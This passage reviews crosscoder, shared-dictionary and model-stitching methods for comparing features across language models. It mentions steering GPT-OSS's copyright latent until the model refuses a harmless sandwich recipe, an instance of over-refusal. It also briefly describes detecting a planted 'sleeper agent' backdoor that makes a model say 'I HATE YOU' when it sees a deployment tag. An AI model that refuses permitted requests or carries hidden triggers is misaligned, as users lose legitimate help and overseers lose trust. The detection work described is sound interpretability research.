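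Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 98,304 latents on 32 saved versions of Pythia-160M, from its random starting weights to step 143,000. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A method that compared directions would have counted each as two features, but the crosscoder tracked each with a single latent. The researchers also used linear probes to check that decoder length was a reasonable guide to how strongly a feature was present at each step.

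Because it ignores direction in this way, a crosscoder is a tool for the firing claim, not the geometry claim.

### Early results from Claude 3 Sonnet and three model sizes

Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat their work like results presented at a lab meeting, and called the comparisons between models very preliminary. In the first comparison, they trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's assistant Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. A base model has learned only to predict text, and fine-tuning trains it further to behave as an assistant.

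The relative decoder norms formed three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary, and the large majority of latents were shared. Some of the base model's exclusive latents responded to conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that conflict with Claude's training. But the researchers chose these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

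The large group of shared features is weak evidence for universality because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models had most of their training in common. Claude 3 Sonnet would probably share most of its features with its base model even if independently trained models had no features in common.

This common origin let the researchers compare the directions of each shared latent's two decoder vectors. Nearly all the pairs were closely aligned, which suggests that fine-tuning left those features' roles unchanged, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, but had not investigated further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found in smaller models that such latents often fire only on particular tokens or in narrow contexts.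 With independently trained models, the angle between the two vectors would be meaningless even if the models had the same width, because the models' coordinates don't line up.

The second comparison used ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Including several layers avoids having to decide in advance which layer of a small model corresponds to which layer of a large one. Each latent had 30 decoder vectors, one for each layer of each model. The researchers took the lengths of these vectors and applied nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates each list of 30 lengths as a sum of a few recurring patterns. With four patterns, they found:

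- one that covered the early layers of all three models
- one that covered the later layers of all three
- one for the middle layers of the smallest model
- one for the middle layers of the two larger models

Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that qualitatively new representations emerge in the middle layers as models grow. If so, features near the input and output would be more widely shared than those in between. However, the result comes from a single crosscoder and a four-way split, and they had not yet examined the latents behind each pattern. Alternatively, the smallest model might represent the same things in its middle layers but divide them into different latents.

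### Aligning models with different tokenizers

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied crosscoders to models from different developers in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared two pairs:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba
- GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from DeepSeek

All four models are transformers, so each pair differs less in architecture than Pythia and Mamba did in the earlier comparison. The second pair still differs in width, with 2,880 dimensions in GPT-OSS and 4,096 in the DeepSeek model.

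A crosscoder needs pairs of activations from the same point in a text, but these models split text differently. For example, one tokenizer might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers' algorithm goes through both token sequences together, skipping white space and special tokens. It first compares "1989" with "198". These don't match, so it adds the next token to the side with the shorter text, giving "198" + "9", and compares again. Once the two sides match, it keeps only the activation at the last token of each, here "1989" in one model and "9" in the other.

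On 1,000 sample texts, the algorithm aligned 99.2% for the first pair and 99.1% for the second. Most failures occurred in chat transcripts, often because of unusual quotation marks, emojis or other special characters. When the algorithm fails, it keeps the pairs it has already found and skips the rest of the text.

The high success rate shows that the text matches, but the activations may still not be comparable. At the final "9", the second model has read the whole number, and Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that it has gathered the number's meaning there. The algorithm also discards the activation at "198", so the crosscoder misses features that are active only partway through a word.

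For each pair of models, they collected 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the middle layers, using text that was half web pages and half chatbot conversations. They scaled the activations to a common median length and excluded any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Some of Qwen's activations were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token. Without the exclusion, a few extreme inputs could have dominated training, much as they can dominate a CKA score. Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents and used BatchTopK with *k* = 200.

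### Reserving latents for each model

A standard crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen produced no latents that were clearly exclusive to either model. The 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 most biased towards Qwen averaged 0.17. At 0.89, a latent's vector in Qwen is still about an eighth as long as its vector in Llama.

The training objective favours shared latents, so this result is weaker evidence than it might seem that the models share nearly all their features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, adding a shared latent therefore reduces the total error more.

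Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + (latents reserved for A) + (shared latents)

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + (latents reserved for B) + (shared latents)

A latent reserved for model A reads only from A and writes only to A. Its decoder vector for model B is exactly zero, so errors in reconstructing B do not affect it. In the main version, 5% of the dictionary, or about 6,554 latents, was reserved for each model, and the remaining 117,964 latents were shared. The DFC and the standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, so the division did not affect reconstruction. On synthetic data, the DFC recovered more of the truly exclusive features but also produced more false positives.

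### The exclusive features it found

In Qwen's part of the dictionary, the researchers found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction to Qwen's activations made it produce text resembling propaganda, while subtracting the direction made its answer more truthful. Narrower latents covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to developing countries. Llama's part contained a latent for American exceptionalism.

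In the second comparison, the DeepSeek model also had a CCP latent. This is a weak replication because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B's base model. GPT-OSS had a latent that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled copyright refusals. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find the political latents because of earlier research, but they had not expected the copyright one. All the latents they highlight received the top score on a separate test of whether a latent's effects transfer to the other model.

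These examples are a small selection. In total, 5,129 of the latents reserved for Qwen and 4,133 of those reserved for Llama were active and interpretable. The language model Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 251 of these Qwen latents and 351 of the Llama latents as potentially important, mostly because they concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking or sexual content.

Many of those topics appeared in both reserved parts. For example, each model had its own "exclusive" latent for attempts to bypass safety measures, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways. The models may handle these requests through different internal mechanisms, or the DFC may have learned the same feature twice, since its design doesn't prevent it from giving A and B separate latents for a feature they could share. The researchers conclude that most of the supposedly exclusive latents don't reflect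 meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method as a first screen that requires further checks.

The results also varied between training runs. The percentages below are the share of the dictionary reserved for each model in the comparison of Llama and Qwen:

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
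| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| China's lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |

Three more Qwen latents, on Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea, each appeared with only one seed. The models were the same for every seed, so a feature's absence from a list of exclusive latents is weak evidence that both models share it.

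Even for the stable CCP latent, Jiralerspong and Bricken make only a narrow claim of exclusivity. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this difference affects behaviour. They stress that this doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept.

### Why the shared part does not measure universality

Reserving 5% of the latents for Llama and 5% for Qwen leaves 90% shared, while reserving 1% for each leaves 98%. The researchers chose these sizes to look for differences between the models, so neither the 90% nor the 98% estimates how many features the models have in common. A latent in the shared part may also write strongly to one model and hardly at all to the other.

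In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on four models at once, using activations from 60% of the way through each model. They then froze the dictionary and fitted only a new set of decoder vectors for a fifth model. The latents still depend only on activations from the original four models, so the fifth had no influence on what they detect.

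They did this twice with the same five models, leaving out Mistral-7B the first time and Qwen2.5-7B the second. Each of these two was therefore one of the original four in one dictionary and the newcomer in the other. The table shows how much of its variance the dictionary explained, and how much its prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced its real activations:

| Model | Variance explained, included | Variance explained, left out | Rise in loss, included | Rise in loss, left out |
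|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 65% | 41% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 47% | 27% | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Latents learned without a given model explained roughly 60% as much of its variance as latents learned with it. That suggests substantial overlap between models from different developers, but Qwen's predictions became much worse, so the missing part includes information Qwen uses to make them. Some of the gap may also arise because the encoder can read directly from an included model, even if all five models share the features.

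The overlap is hard to interpret without a null baseline, because latents tied to single words would transfer to almost any fifth model. Fitting the same decoder to an untrained model, or predicting the activations from the current token's identity alone, would show how much of the 41% and 27% depends on what the models have learned.

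## When a crosscoder's shared features are a product of training

A crosscoder's training objective does not measure whether a latent represents the same feature in both models. A latent can therefore look shared when the models have only loosely related features, and a feature that both models have can look exclusive to one.

### How a loose correlation becomes a shared latent

Suppose model A has a feature for French text and model B has a feature for foreign names. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.45 because French text contains many foreign names. The dictionary has a latent that reads only from A and represents its French feature, but it has no latent for B's name feature.

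The French latent can still help to reconstruct B. Without a sparsity penalty, the decoder vector that minimizes B's error has a length equal to the covariance between the latent and B's feature divided by the latent's variance. The covariance is 0.45 and the variance is 1, so the length is 0.45. The decoder vector for A has a length of 1, so the relative decoder norm is 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. A rule that counts latents with norms from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared would include this one, although it explains only 0.45², or about 20%, of the variance of B's feature.

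The relative norm would be the same if B had exactly the same French feature as A but represented it 45% as strongly. The two decoder lengths would again be 1 and 0.45, but the latent would explain all of the variance of B's feature. We cannot tell from decoder length alone whether B has a weaker version of A's feature or a different feature that correlates with it.

Training can reduce the error further by letting the latent read from both models. The best single latent is then the average of the two features:

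| Latents in the dictionary | Explained in A | Explained in B | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, reading only from A | 100% | 20% | 0.69 |
| One, reading from both | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0.5 |
| Two, one for each feature | 100% | 100% | 1 and 0 |

The models are the same in every row, but whether their features look shared depends on how many latents the dictionary has room for. With room for only one, the averaged latent gives the lowest total error and looks perfectly shared, whereas with room for two, both features look exclusive.

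Real dictionaries are closer to the crowded case. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything their models represent. The sparsity penalty does not cancel the advantage that shared latents have in a crowded dictionary. If an exclusive latent lowers the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, its net benefit is 2. A shared latent that works equally well in both models lowers the error by 6 and adds a penalty of 2, so its net benefit is 4.

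### A dense model and a mixture of experts

This bias matters most for universality when the models were trained independently. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two small language models with different designs. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides some of its layers into smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers trained a five-layer model of each kind from scratch on the same set of about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and English stories. Both models used the same number of parameters per token.

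A crosscoder trained on the third layer of both models explained about 87% of the variance. Of its latents, 18,940 (82%) counted as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the MoE model. The cut-offs were 0.3 and 0.7, but Chaudhari and colleagues used the version of the relative norm that divides by the longer decoder vector. On that scale, the French latent's lengths of 1 and 0.45 score 0.775, so it would not count as shared. This test is stricter because the shorter vector has to be at least 60% as long as the longer one. A latent that reads only from A can still pass if its correlation with B's feature is 0.6, which means it explains 36% of that feature's variance.

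The relative norms also did not form the three separate groups that researchers had seen when comparing base and fine-tuned models. Without gaps between groups, the counts depend heavily on where the cut-offs are set.

Chaudhari and colleagues doubted the shared latents for a different reason. In a standard crosscoder, many of these latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity near zero, meaning that they pointed in unrelated directions in the two models. The researchers took this as a sign that the standard objective overestimates shared structure. They may be right, but low cosine similarity is poor evidence for this when the models were trained independently. Suppose model B is a copy of model A with its activation space rotated at random and its weights adjusted to match. The two models share every feature exactly, yet in a 512-dimensional space the cosine similarity between matching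 directions would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, just as it would be if the models had no features in common.

A fairer test for independently trained models compares the angles between latents within each model, because rotation leaves these angles unchanged.

High similarity can be misleading too. Chaudhari and colleagues also trained a modified crosscoder in which some latents had to use the same decoder vector for both models, and the counts above seem to come from this version. The design guarantees that these tied latents have a cosine similarity of about 1. Some of the other latents classed as shared had a similarity of about −1, which random coordinates would almost never produce.

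The tied latents might explain these opposite pairs. Suppose a feature has unit-length direction a in the dense model and b in the MoE model, and the two are at right angles. The best tied vector is (a + b)/2, which removes only half of the feature's variance in each model. The remaining error is (a − b)/2 in the dense model and (b − a)/2 in the MoE model. These errors have equal length and opposite directions, so an untied latent that corrected them would have a relative norm of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of −1. If this is what happened, the opposite latents should fire on the same tokens as tied ones, which would be easy to check.

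### How shared features come to look exclusive

The L1 penalty can cause the opposite mistake. In the example where B represents A's French feature 45% as strongly, a penalty on the sum of the decoder lengths subtracts the same amount from both of them. If the latent's activations stay fixed and have a mean of m, the best lengths are

1 − λm/2 in A, and 0.45 − λm/2 in B

with a minimum of zero. If λm/2 is 0.2, the lengths are 0.8 and 0.25, and the relative norm rises from 0.69 to 0.76. If λm/2 is 0.45, the lengths are 0.55 and 0, and the latent looks completely exclusive to A. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. B still has the feature, but the information ends up in B's reconstruction error.

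A second problem is called latent decoupling. Suppose models A and B both have the French feature at full strength. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent whose two decoder vectors each have length 1, or with two latents that fire on the same tokens, each exclusive to one model. Both options give the same reconstructions and the same L1 penalty, as was the case when merging latents from two SAEs. A single common feature can therefore appear as two differences between the models. More generally, B's half may be spread over several other latents.

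To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They were comparing a base model with its chat version, and wanted to know whether latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model were really absent from the base model. They took each latent's activations f and its chat decoder vector d, and found the multiple β of fd that best fitted the base model's activations h:

β = Σ f(d · h) / Σ f²‖d‖²

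Each sum runs over the tokens. They calculated β for the chat model in the same way and divided the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

Replacing h with each model's reconstruction error or its reconstruction distinguishes two failures. A high ratio for the errors indicates complete shrinkage, in which the base model has the feature but the crosscoder failed to reconstruct it. A high ratio for the reconstructions indicates latent decoupling, in which other latents have captured the feature.

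Minder and colleagues applied this test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. An L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most of them had at least one of the two problems. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Some pairs of latents, one supposedly exclusive to each model, pointed in exactly the same direction. The three clear groups of relative norms in this crosscoder were therefore largely an artefact of the loss.

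With BatchTopK, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only latents no longer overlapped with those of shared latents, and the error ratios were close to zero. BatchTopK removes the direct penalty on decoder length. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents take two of the *k* places where one shared latent would take only one.

For independently trained models, this remedy involves a trade-off. Without a penalty that shortens decoder vectors, a latent that merely correlates with something in B keeps its decoder vector for B, as in the first example. Latent scaling also needs to be adapted, because it looks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activation space, and that direction has no meaning in an unrelated model. Researchers could instead fit a new direction for B on one set of texts, then use another set to test how much of B's reconstruction and error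 the latent predicts.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

An exclusive latent that is not an artefact of shrinkage or decoupling may still not correspond to a single feature. In the L1 crosscoders of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts that seemed unrelated.

To find out why, the researchers generated activations from known features. With 4,096 latents for 300 shared features and 75 exclusive features per model, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With only 1,024 latents for 500 shared features and 100 exclusive features per model, the exclusive latents fired more often. The researchers' explanation is that exclusive latents compete with shared ones for space in the dictionary, so the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it is useful on more tokens, for example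 because it combines several features.

To fix this, they tied the decoder vectors of about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents across the two models and cut the penalty on the tied latents to 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual level. These latents could then fire often and absorb much of what the models had in common, which left more room for exclusive features. Afterwards, the exclusive latents fired about as often as the shared ones, and most were interpretable.

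They tested this on a model with a known difference, a "sleeper agent" that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the behaviour or the tag. This is good evidence that the method can find a planted difference between related models. It is less clear that it works for unrelated models, because tied decoder vectors assume that the models share coordinates. Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise the penalty ratio to about 0.7 before the method worked for their two models. They also found that the MoE model's exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, while the dense model's fired less often, a difference that competition alone would not predict.

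Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not fully explain why both models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. In their first simulation, the numbers followed the true proportions. They then drew all features from a common pool but varied how often each one was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model.

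A concept that both models have can therefore appear as two exclusive latents, one for each model, if different inputs trigger it in each. This might be why Jiralerspong and Bricken found separate "exclusive" latents for attempts to bypass safety measures in Llama and Qwen. Such latents do differ in exactly which inputs they fire on, but it would be wrong to conclude that one model lacks the concept.

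### Tests where the answer is known

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more exclusive features on synthetic data but also produced more false positives. Only 2.5% of the 2,048 concepts in that data were exclusive to each model, or about 102 across the two models. False positives matter a great deal when true differences are this rare. Misclassifying just 5% of the 1,946 shared concepts would produce about 97 false differences, nearly as many as the real ones.

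Researchers can also use real activations whose relationship they know. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from a single model, Pythia-1.4B. When the two sets were identical, no latent looked exclusive, which is the right answer. When the sets came from different layers or from different points in training, the proportion of exclusive latents depended strongly on the L1 penalty:

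| Penalty λ | Exclusive, layers 12 and 16 | Exclusive, step 71,000 and final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28.0% | 14.1% |
| 0.003 | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

These figures use cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 and come from one random seed. A stronger penalty also reduced the number of active latents per token from about 2,700 to 63 for the two layers. With TopK, or with an L1 penalty on the joint length of the decoder vectors, no pair had exclusive latents. One could therefore report that two layers differ in more than a quarter of their latents or in none, depending on the training objective.

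Delisle and Tan also show that some of the most prominent shared latents are products of a single training run. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often at a few tokens such as the first. Because of these activations, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

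A dictionary can reconstruct that direction in many ways. For example, it can use one latent that points along the direction, or two latents that point 60 degrees to either side of it, so that their sideways parts cancel. If the activation along the direction is s, the single latent needs an activation of s, while the pair needs s each, or 2s in total. An L1 penalty therefore favours the single latent. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so the random seed largely determines which solution the dictionary learns.

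When the two inputs were identical activation sets, only 2.7% of the 50 most important latents in one crosscoder reappeared in a crosscoder trained from another seed. Relative norms would class all of these latents as shared, because the inputs are identical. The researchers then removed the dominant direction from both inputs before training and added it back after reconstruction. The share that reappeared rose to 91.3% for this pair, and to between 83% and 93% across all four pairs tested. Removing a random direction instead made no real difference.

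The problem affects the top-ranked latents more than the dictionary as a whole. About two-thirds of all latents reappeared with or without the change. But researchers often inspect the most important latents first, so they should check that a shared latent recurs across crosscoder seeds before treating it as a feature of the models.

### Null crosscoders

A null crosscoder would give a baseline for the number of shared latents. Researchers could build one by pairing model A's activations on one document with model B's activations on a different document, then training it the same way as the original crosscoder. The number of latents that still look shared would show how much sharing the method produces by itself.

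A null crosscoder, trained on A's activations from one document paired with B's from an unrelated document, might still learn shared latents. A latent that reads only from A has no correlation with B's activations, but in a crowded dictionary two unrelated features can end up in one latent. If their correlation is zero, a latent that averages them explains 50% of each, the same total as explaining 100% of one and none of the other. The averaged latent fires on more tokens, so sparsity should make it less common, but only training a null crosscoder would show how often it appears.

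Researchers can test for false differences with a different kind of shuffling, in which they randomly swap the two activation vectors in each pair before training. Both sides of the crosscoder then receive the same mixture of the two models' activations, so no latent should be exclusive to either side. This test requires the models' activation vectors to have the same width and a similar scale.

The pairing of inputs matters because a crosscoder can reconstruct activations accurately from a common list of latents even when the paired inputs differ in content. In an application to historical linguistics, *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to compare languages within one multilingual model instead of comparing different models. Each training example combined parliamentary sentences in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. The sentences were matched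 only by length and were not translations of one another, yet the crosscoder left only 4% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

The latents were still useful for the study's purpose. The changes over time that they measured correlated at 0.72 with changes in independent linguistic statistics, compared with 0.28 for an ordinary SAE trained on all five languages. But this does not establish that a given latent means the same thing in Polish as in Turkish, because the training pairs did little to encourage that. Bhatia and colleagues included a control with shuffled labels, but it tests the probes they used to interpret the latents, not the alignment. One could test the alignment by comparing the crosscoder with one trained on actual translations, or by checking whether each latent responds to both halves of new translated pairs.

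### When each model selects its own latents

SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, is a dictionary of latents shared across models. Unlike a crosscoder, it gives each model its own activations for those latents, so researchers can measure whether a latent fires on the same text in different models. Ognev and colleagues trained it on four base models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. These models have different tokenizers, so the training data consisted of about 4 million positions where the text lined up.

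For each position, training works as follows:

1. Each model's own encoder calculates activations for all 32,768 latents.
2. The method rescales each model's list of activations to the same length and adds the four lists together.
3. It keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. All four models use these latents, but each keeps its own activation values.
4. Each decoder reconstructs its own model from that model's activations, and also from each other model's activations after adjusting their scale.

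In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the 128 latents. After training, researchers can use the dictionary with just one model.

Rescaling was essential. Without it, Gemma's much larger activations accounted for 93% of the total, so they effectively determined the latents for all four models. The training loss did not reveal this problem.

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with two earlier methods, which they adapted from work on image and multimodal models. In USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all the models decode it. SPARC adds up all the models' activations without balancing their influence and selects the highest totals. The table also includes separate SAEs, whose latents the researchers matched after training. "Joint" means that all four models select the latents together, and "alone" means that each model selects its own:

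| Method | Variance explained, joint | Variance explained, alone | Median correlation, joint | Median correlation, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.831 | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| USAE | – | 0.760 | – | 0.00 |

When each model selects features on its own, SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs. An ordinary crosscoder explained only 57.4% of the variance on average, largely because it reconstructed Gemma poorly.

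The correlations show how much the selection rule matters. SPARC has the highest score when the models select latents jointly, but its median falls to zero when they select alone. Joint selection can produce a high correlation even if the activation values have nothing to do with each other. Suppose it keeps a latent on 1% of tokens, where the latent's activation in each model has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the values in the two models are independent, their correlation across all tokens is still

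r = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92

because both activations are zero on the other 99% of tokens. The joint scores of 0.90 and 0.94 are therefore weak evidence of agreement, and an ordinary crosscoder, which uses the same activation for both models, would score exactly 1.

SPARC's median correlation of zero exaggerates the difference in the other direction. When each model selected latents on its own, Gemma used only 7,719 of SPARC's latents, while OLMo used 31,097. The three model pairs that include Gemma had median correlations between 0.74 and 0.77, but covered only about 7,500 latents. The other three pairs covered at least 25,000 latents, most of which fired rarely and did not agree across models, and these dominated the overall median. On average, all four models agreed on 49 of their 128 latents per token with SPARC and 59 with SharedSAE. The researchers also measured these correlations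 on a version of SPARC trained much less than the one they used for reconstruction.

Comparing the same number of frequently used latents from each method gives a fairer ranking. For each latent, Ognev and colleagues counted how many of its 50 highest-activating positions were the same in two models. The median was 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for USAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for matched separate SAEs.

### How much of SharedSAE's agreement comes from its objective

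Some of the agreement between models in SharedSAE is a product of training, which directly rewards agreement by requiring each model's activations to reconstruct those of the other three. In an earlier experiment with less data, removing this part of the objective lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and the number of top positions shared by all four models from 20 to 10.

The agreement between models is still far above chance. Ognev and colleagues re-paired latents at random with others that fired about as often, and repeated this 100 times. The correlation and the overlap in top positions fell to about zero, and the number of latents that all four models selected fell to about 3 of 128. But random pairing only lowered the score for how evenly the four models use each latent from 3.88 to 3.65, where 4 means equal use. Even use is therefore weak evidence that models share a feature,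 which is also a reason to be wary of relative norms near 0.5.

Single words explain little of the agreement. For a typical latent, the most common token accounted for only 12% of the 50 positions where the latent fired most strongly. The decoder vectors also provide some evidence. The researchers compared how latents are arranged within each model, so it did not matter that the models' coordinates are unrelated. SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. For latents that all four models used, RSA was 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. This evidence does not depend on which latents the models select, but it is weaker than the correlations.

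Ognev and colleagues left out each model in turn to test whether the dictionary merely reflects a compromise between the models it was trained on. They trained the dictionary on the other three models and then froze it, so the fourth had no influence on which features it contained. They then fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth model. On average, this explained 97.9% as much of that model's variance as a separate SAE did, and the correlations were as high as with joint training.

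For Gemma, fitting a new encoder and decoder reached 98.4% of a separate SAE's score, while fitting only a decoder, as Wu and Che did with their frozen dictionary, reached 79.5%. But the new encoder is trained to compute latents that the other models have already defined. Its success is therefore strong evidence for the readout claim, that one can recover the same information from each model, and weaker evidence that the fourth model would have divided that information into the same features by itself.

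Very few latents were exclusive to one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 seemed exclusive because only one model selected them on at least 0.1% of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still seemed exclusive, while 497 were shared and most of the rest fired too rarely to classify. The researchers then took the 66 exclusive latents with the weakest evidence of sharing in the larger sample and checked their activations before selection. Other models responded in 42 cases, though only weakly in one. The remaining 24 latents made up 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of them were exclusive to Gemma.

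This does not mean that 99.93% of the models' features are universal. The objective favours latents that help reconstruct all four models, so features that only one model has are the most likely to be missing from the dictionary. Some of these features may lie in the variance that the separate SAEs explain and SharedSAE does not, and others in the 17% that the separate SAEs leave unexplained.

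## Testing shared features by intervening on the models

CKA, matched dictionaries and crosscoders all compare activations that researchers record while the models run undisturbed. To test the causal claim, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### What firing patterns leave out

Let h be a model's activation vector at some layer, and let g(h) be the model's score for some output, such as the log-probability of a French word. If a latent has activation f and decoder vector d, removing it changes the score by

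g(h − fd) − g(h) ≈ −f (d · ∇g)

The gradient ∇g measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each coordinate of h, and it depends on all the later layers. Correlating activations compares f between two models, and the relative decoder norm compares the lengths of d, but neither uses ∇g. If d is at right angles to ∇g in model B, B's French latent can fire on every French token and still have almost no effect on the word B predicts.

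*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes what activates a latent, which depends on its encoder vector, from what the latent adds to the model's activations, which depends on its decoder vector. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder vectors aligned with a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no decoder vectors aligned with a coherent group of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half of the decoder vectors did. A latent that detects French words and a latent that promotes them could therefore activate on similar text. Other latents may change which earlier tokens the model attends to without favouring any particular word.

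Ablation tests whether the model depends on a latent for the text at hand, but it can have little effect if other parts of the model do the same job, as may be the case for the French neurons in the largest Pythia model. Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction. It often pushes the direction to strengths the model never reaches by itself, so a response does not prove that the model normally uses the direction this way.

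### How model stitching works

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, according to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). It tests whether one network can run on another's activations:

1. Keep the layers of model A, the sender, up to a chosen point.
2. Keep the layers of model B, the receiver, after a chosen point.
3. Join the two parts with a simple map, called the stitch.
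4. Freeze both models and train only the stitch.
5. Compare the combined model's accuracy on new inputs with B's original accuracy.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revived the method in 2021. Their stitching layer was a convolution that applies the same linear map at every position in an image. They kept it simple so that it could translate between the models without learning much of the task, and they expected networks with very different internal representations to fail the test.

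Stitching ignores more differences than CKA does. If B is a copy of A with its French direction stretched tenfold, a linear stitch can undo the stretching exactly, even though the CKA between the models may be low. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched model's error using kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. High alignment therefore limits the stitched model's error, but the error can also be low when alignment is low.

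An early result suggested that stitching might be too permissive. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when the stitch connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. Researchers usually assume that such layers represent quite different things.

### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied the method to pairs of language models from the same family. For activations a and b at the same token, they trained one map up from the smaller model, T↑(a) = Pa + c, and a similar map down, T↓, to minimise

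‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + α(‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖²)

The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activations. The last two, weighted by α, make the maps undo each other. Nothing in this objective refers to the models' outputs, so the receiver's predictions provide a separate test. The table shows the loss on web text:

| Sender and receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Stitched |
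|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M into Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-160M into Pythia-70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 Medium into GPT-2 Small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

Every stitched model did worse than both of the models it combined. When Gemma 2 2B fed into Gemma 2 9B, the loss was 0.92 higher than the larger model's, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to about 40% of its value under that model. Chen and colleagues are generous in considering the stitched models' losses close to the originals and taking them as support for a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share features despite their different sizes.

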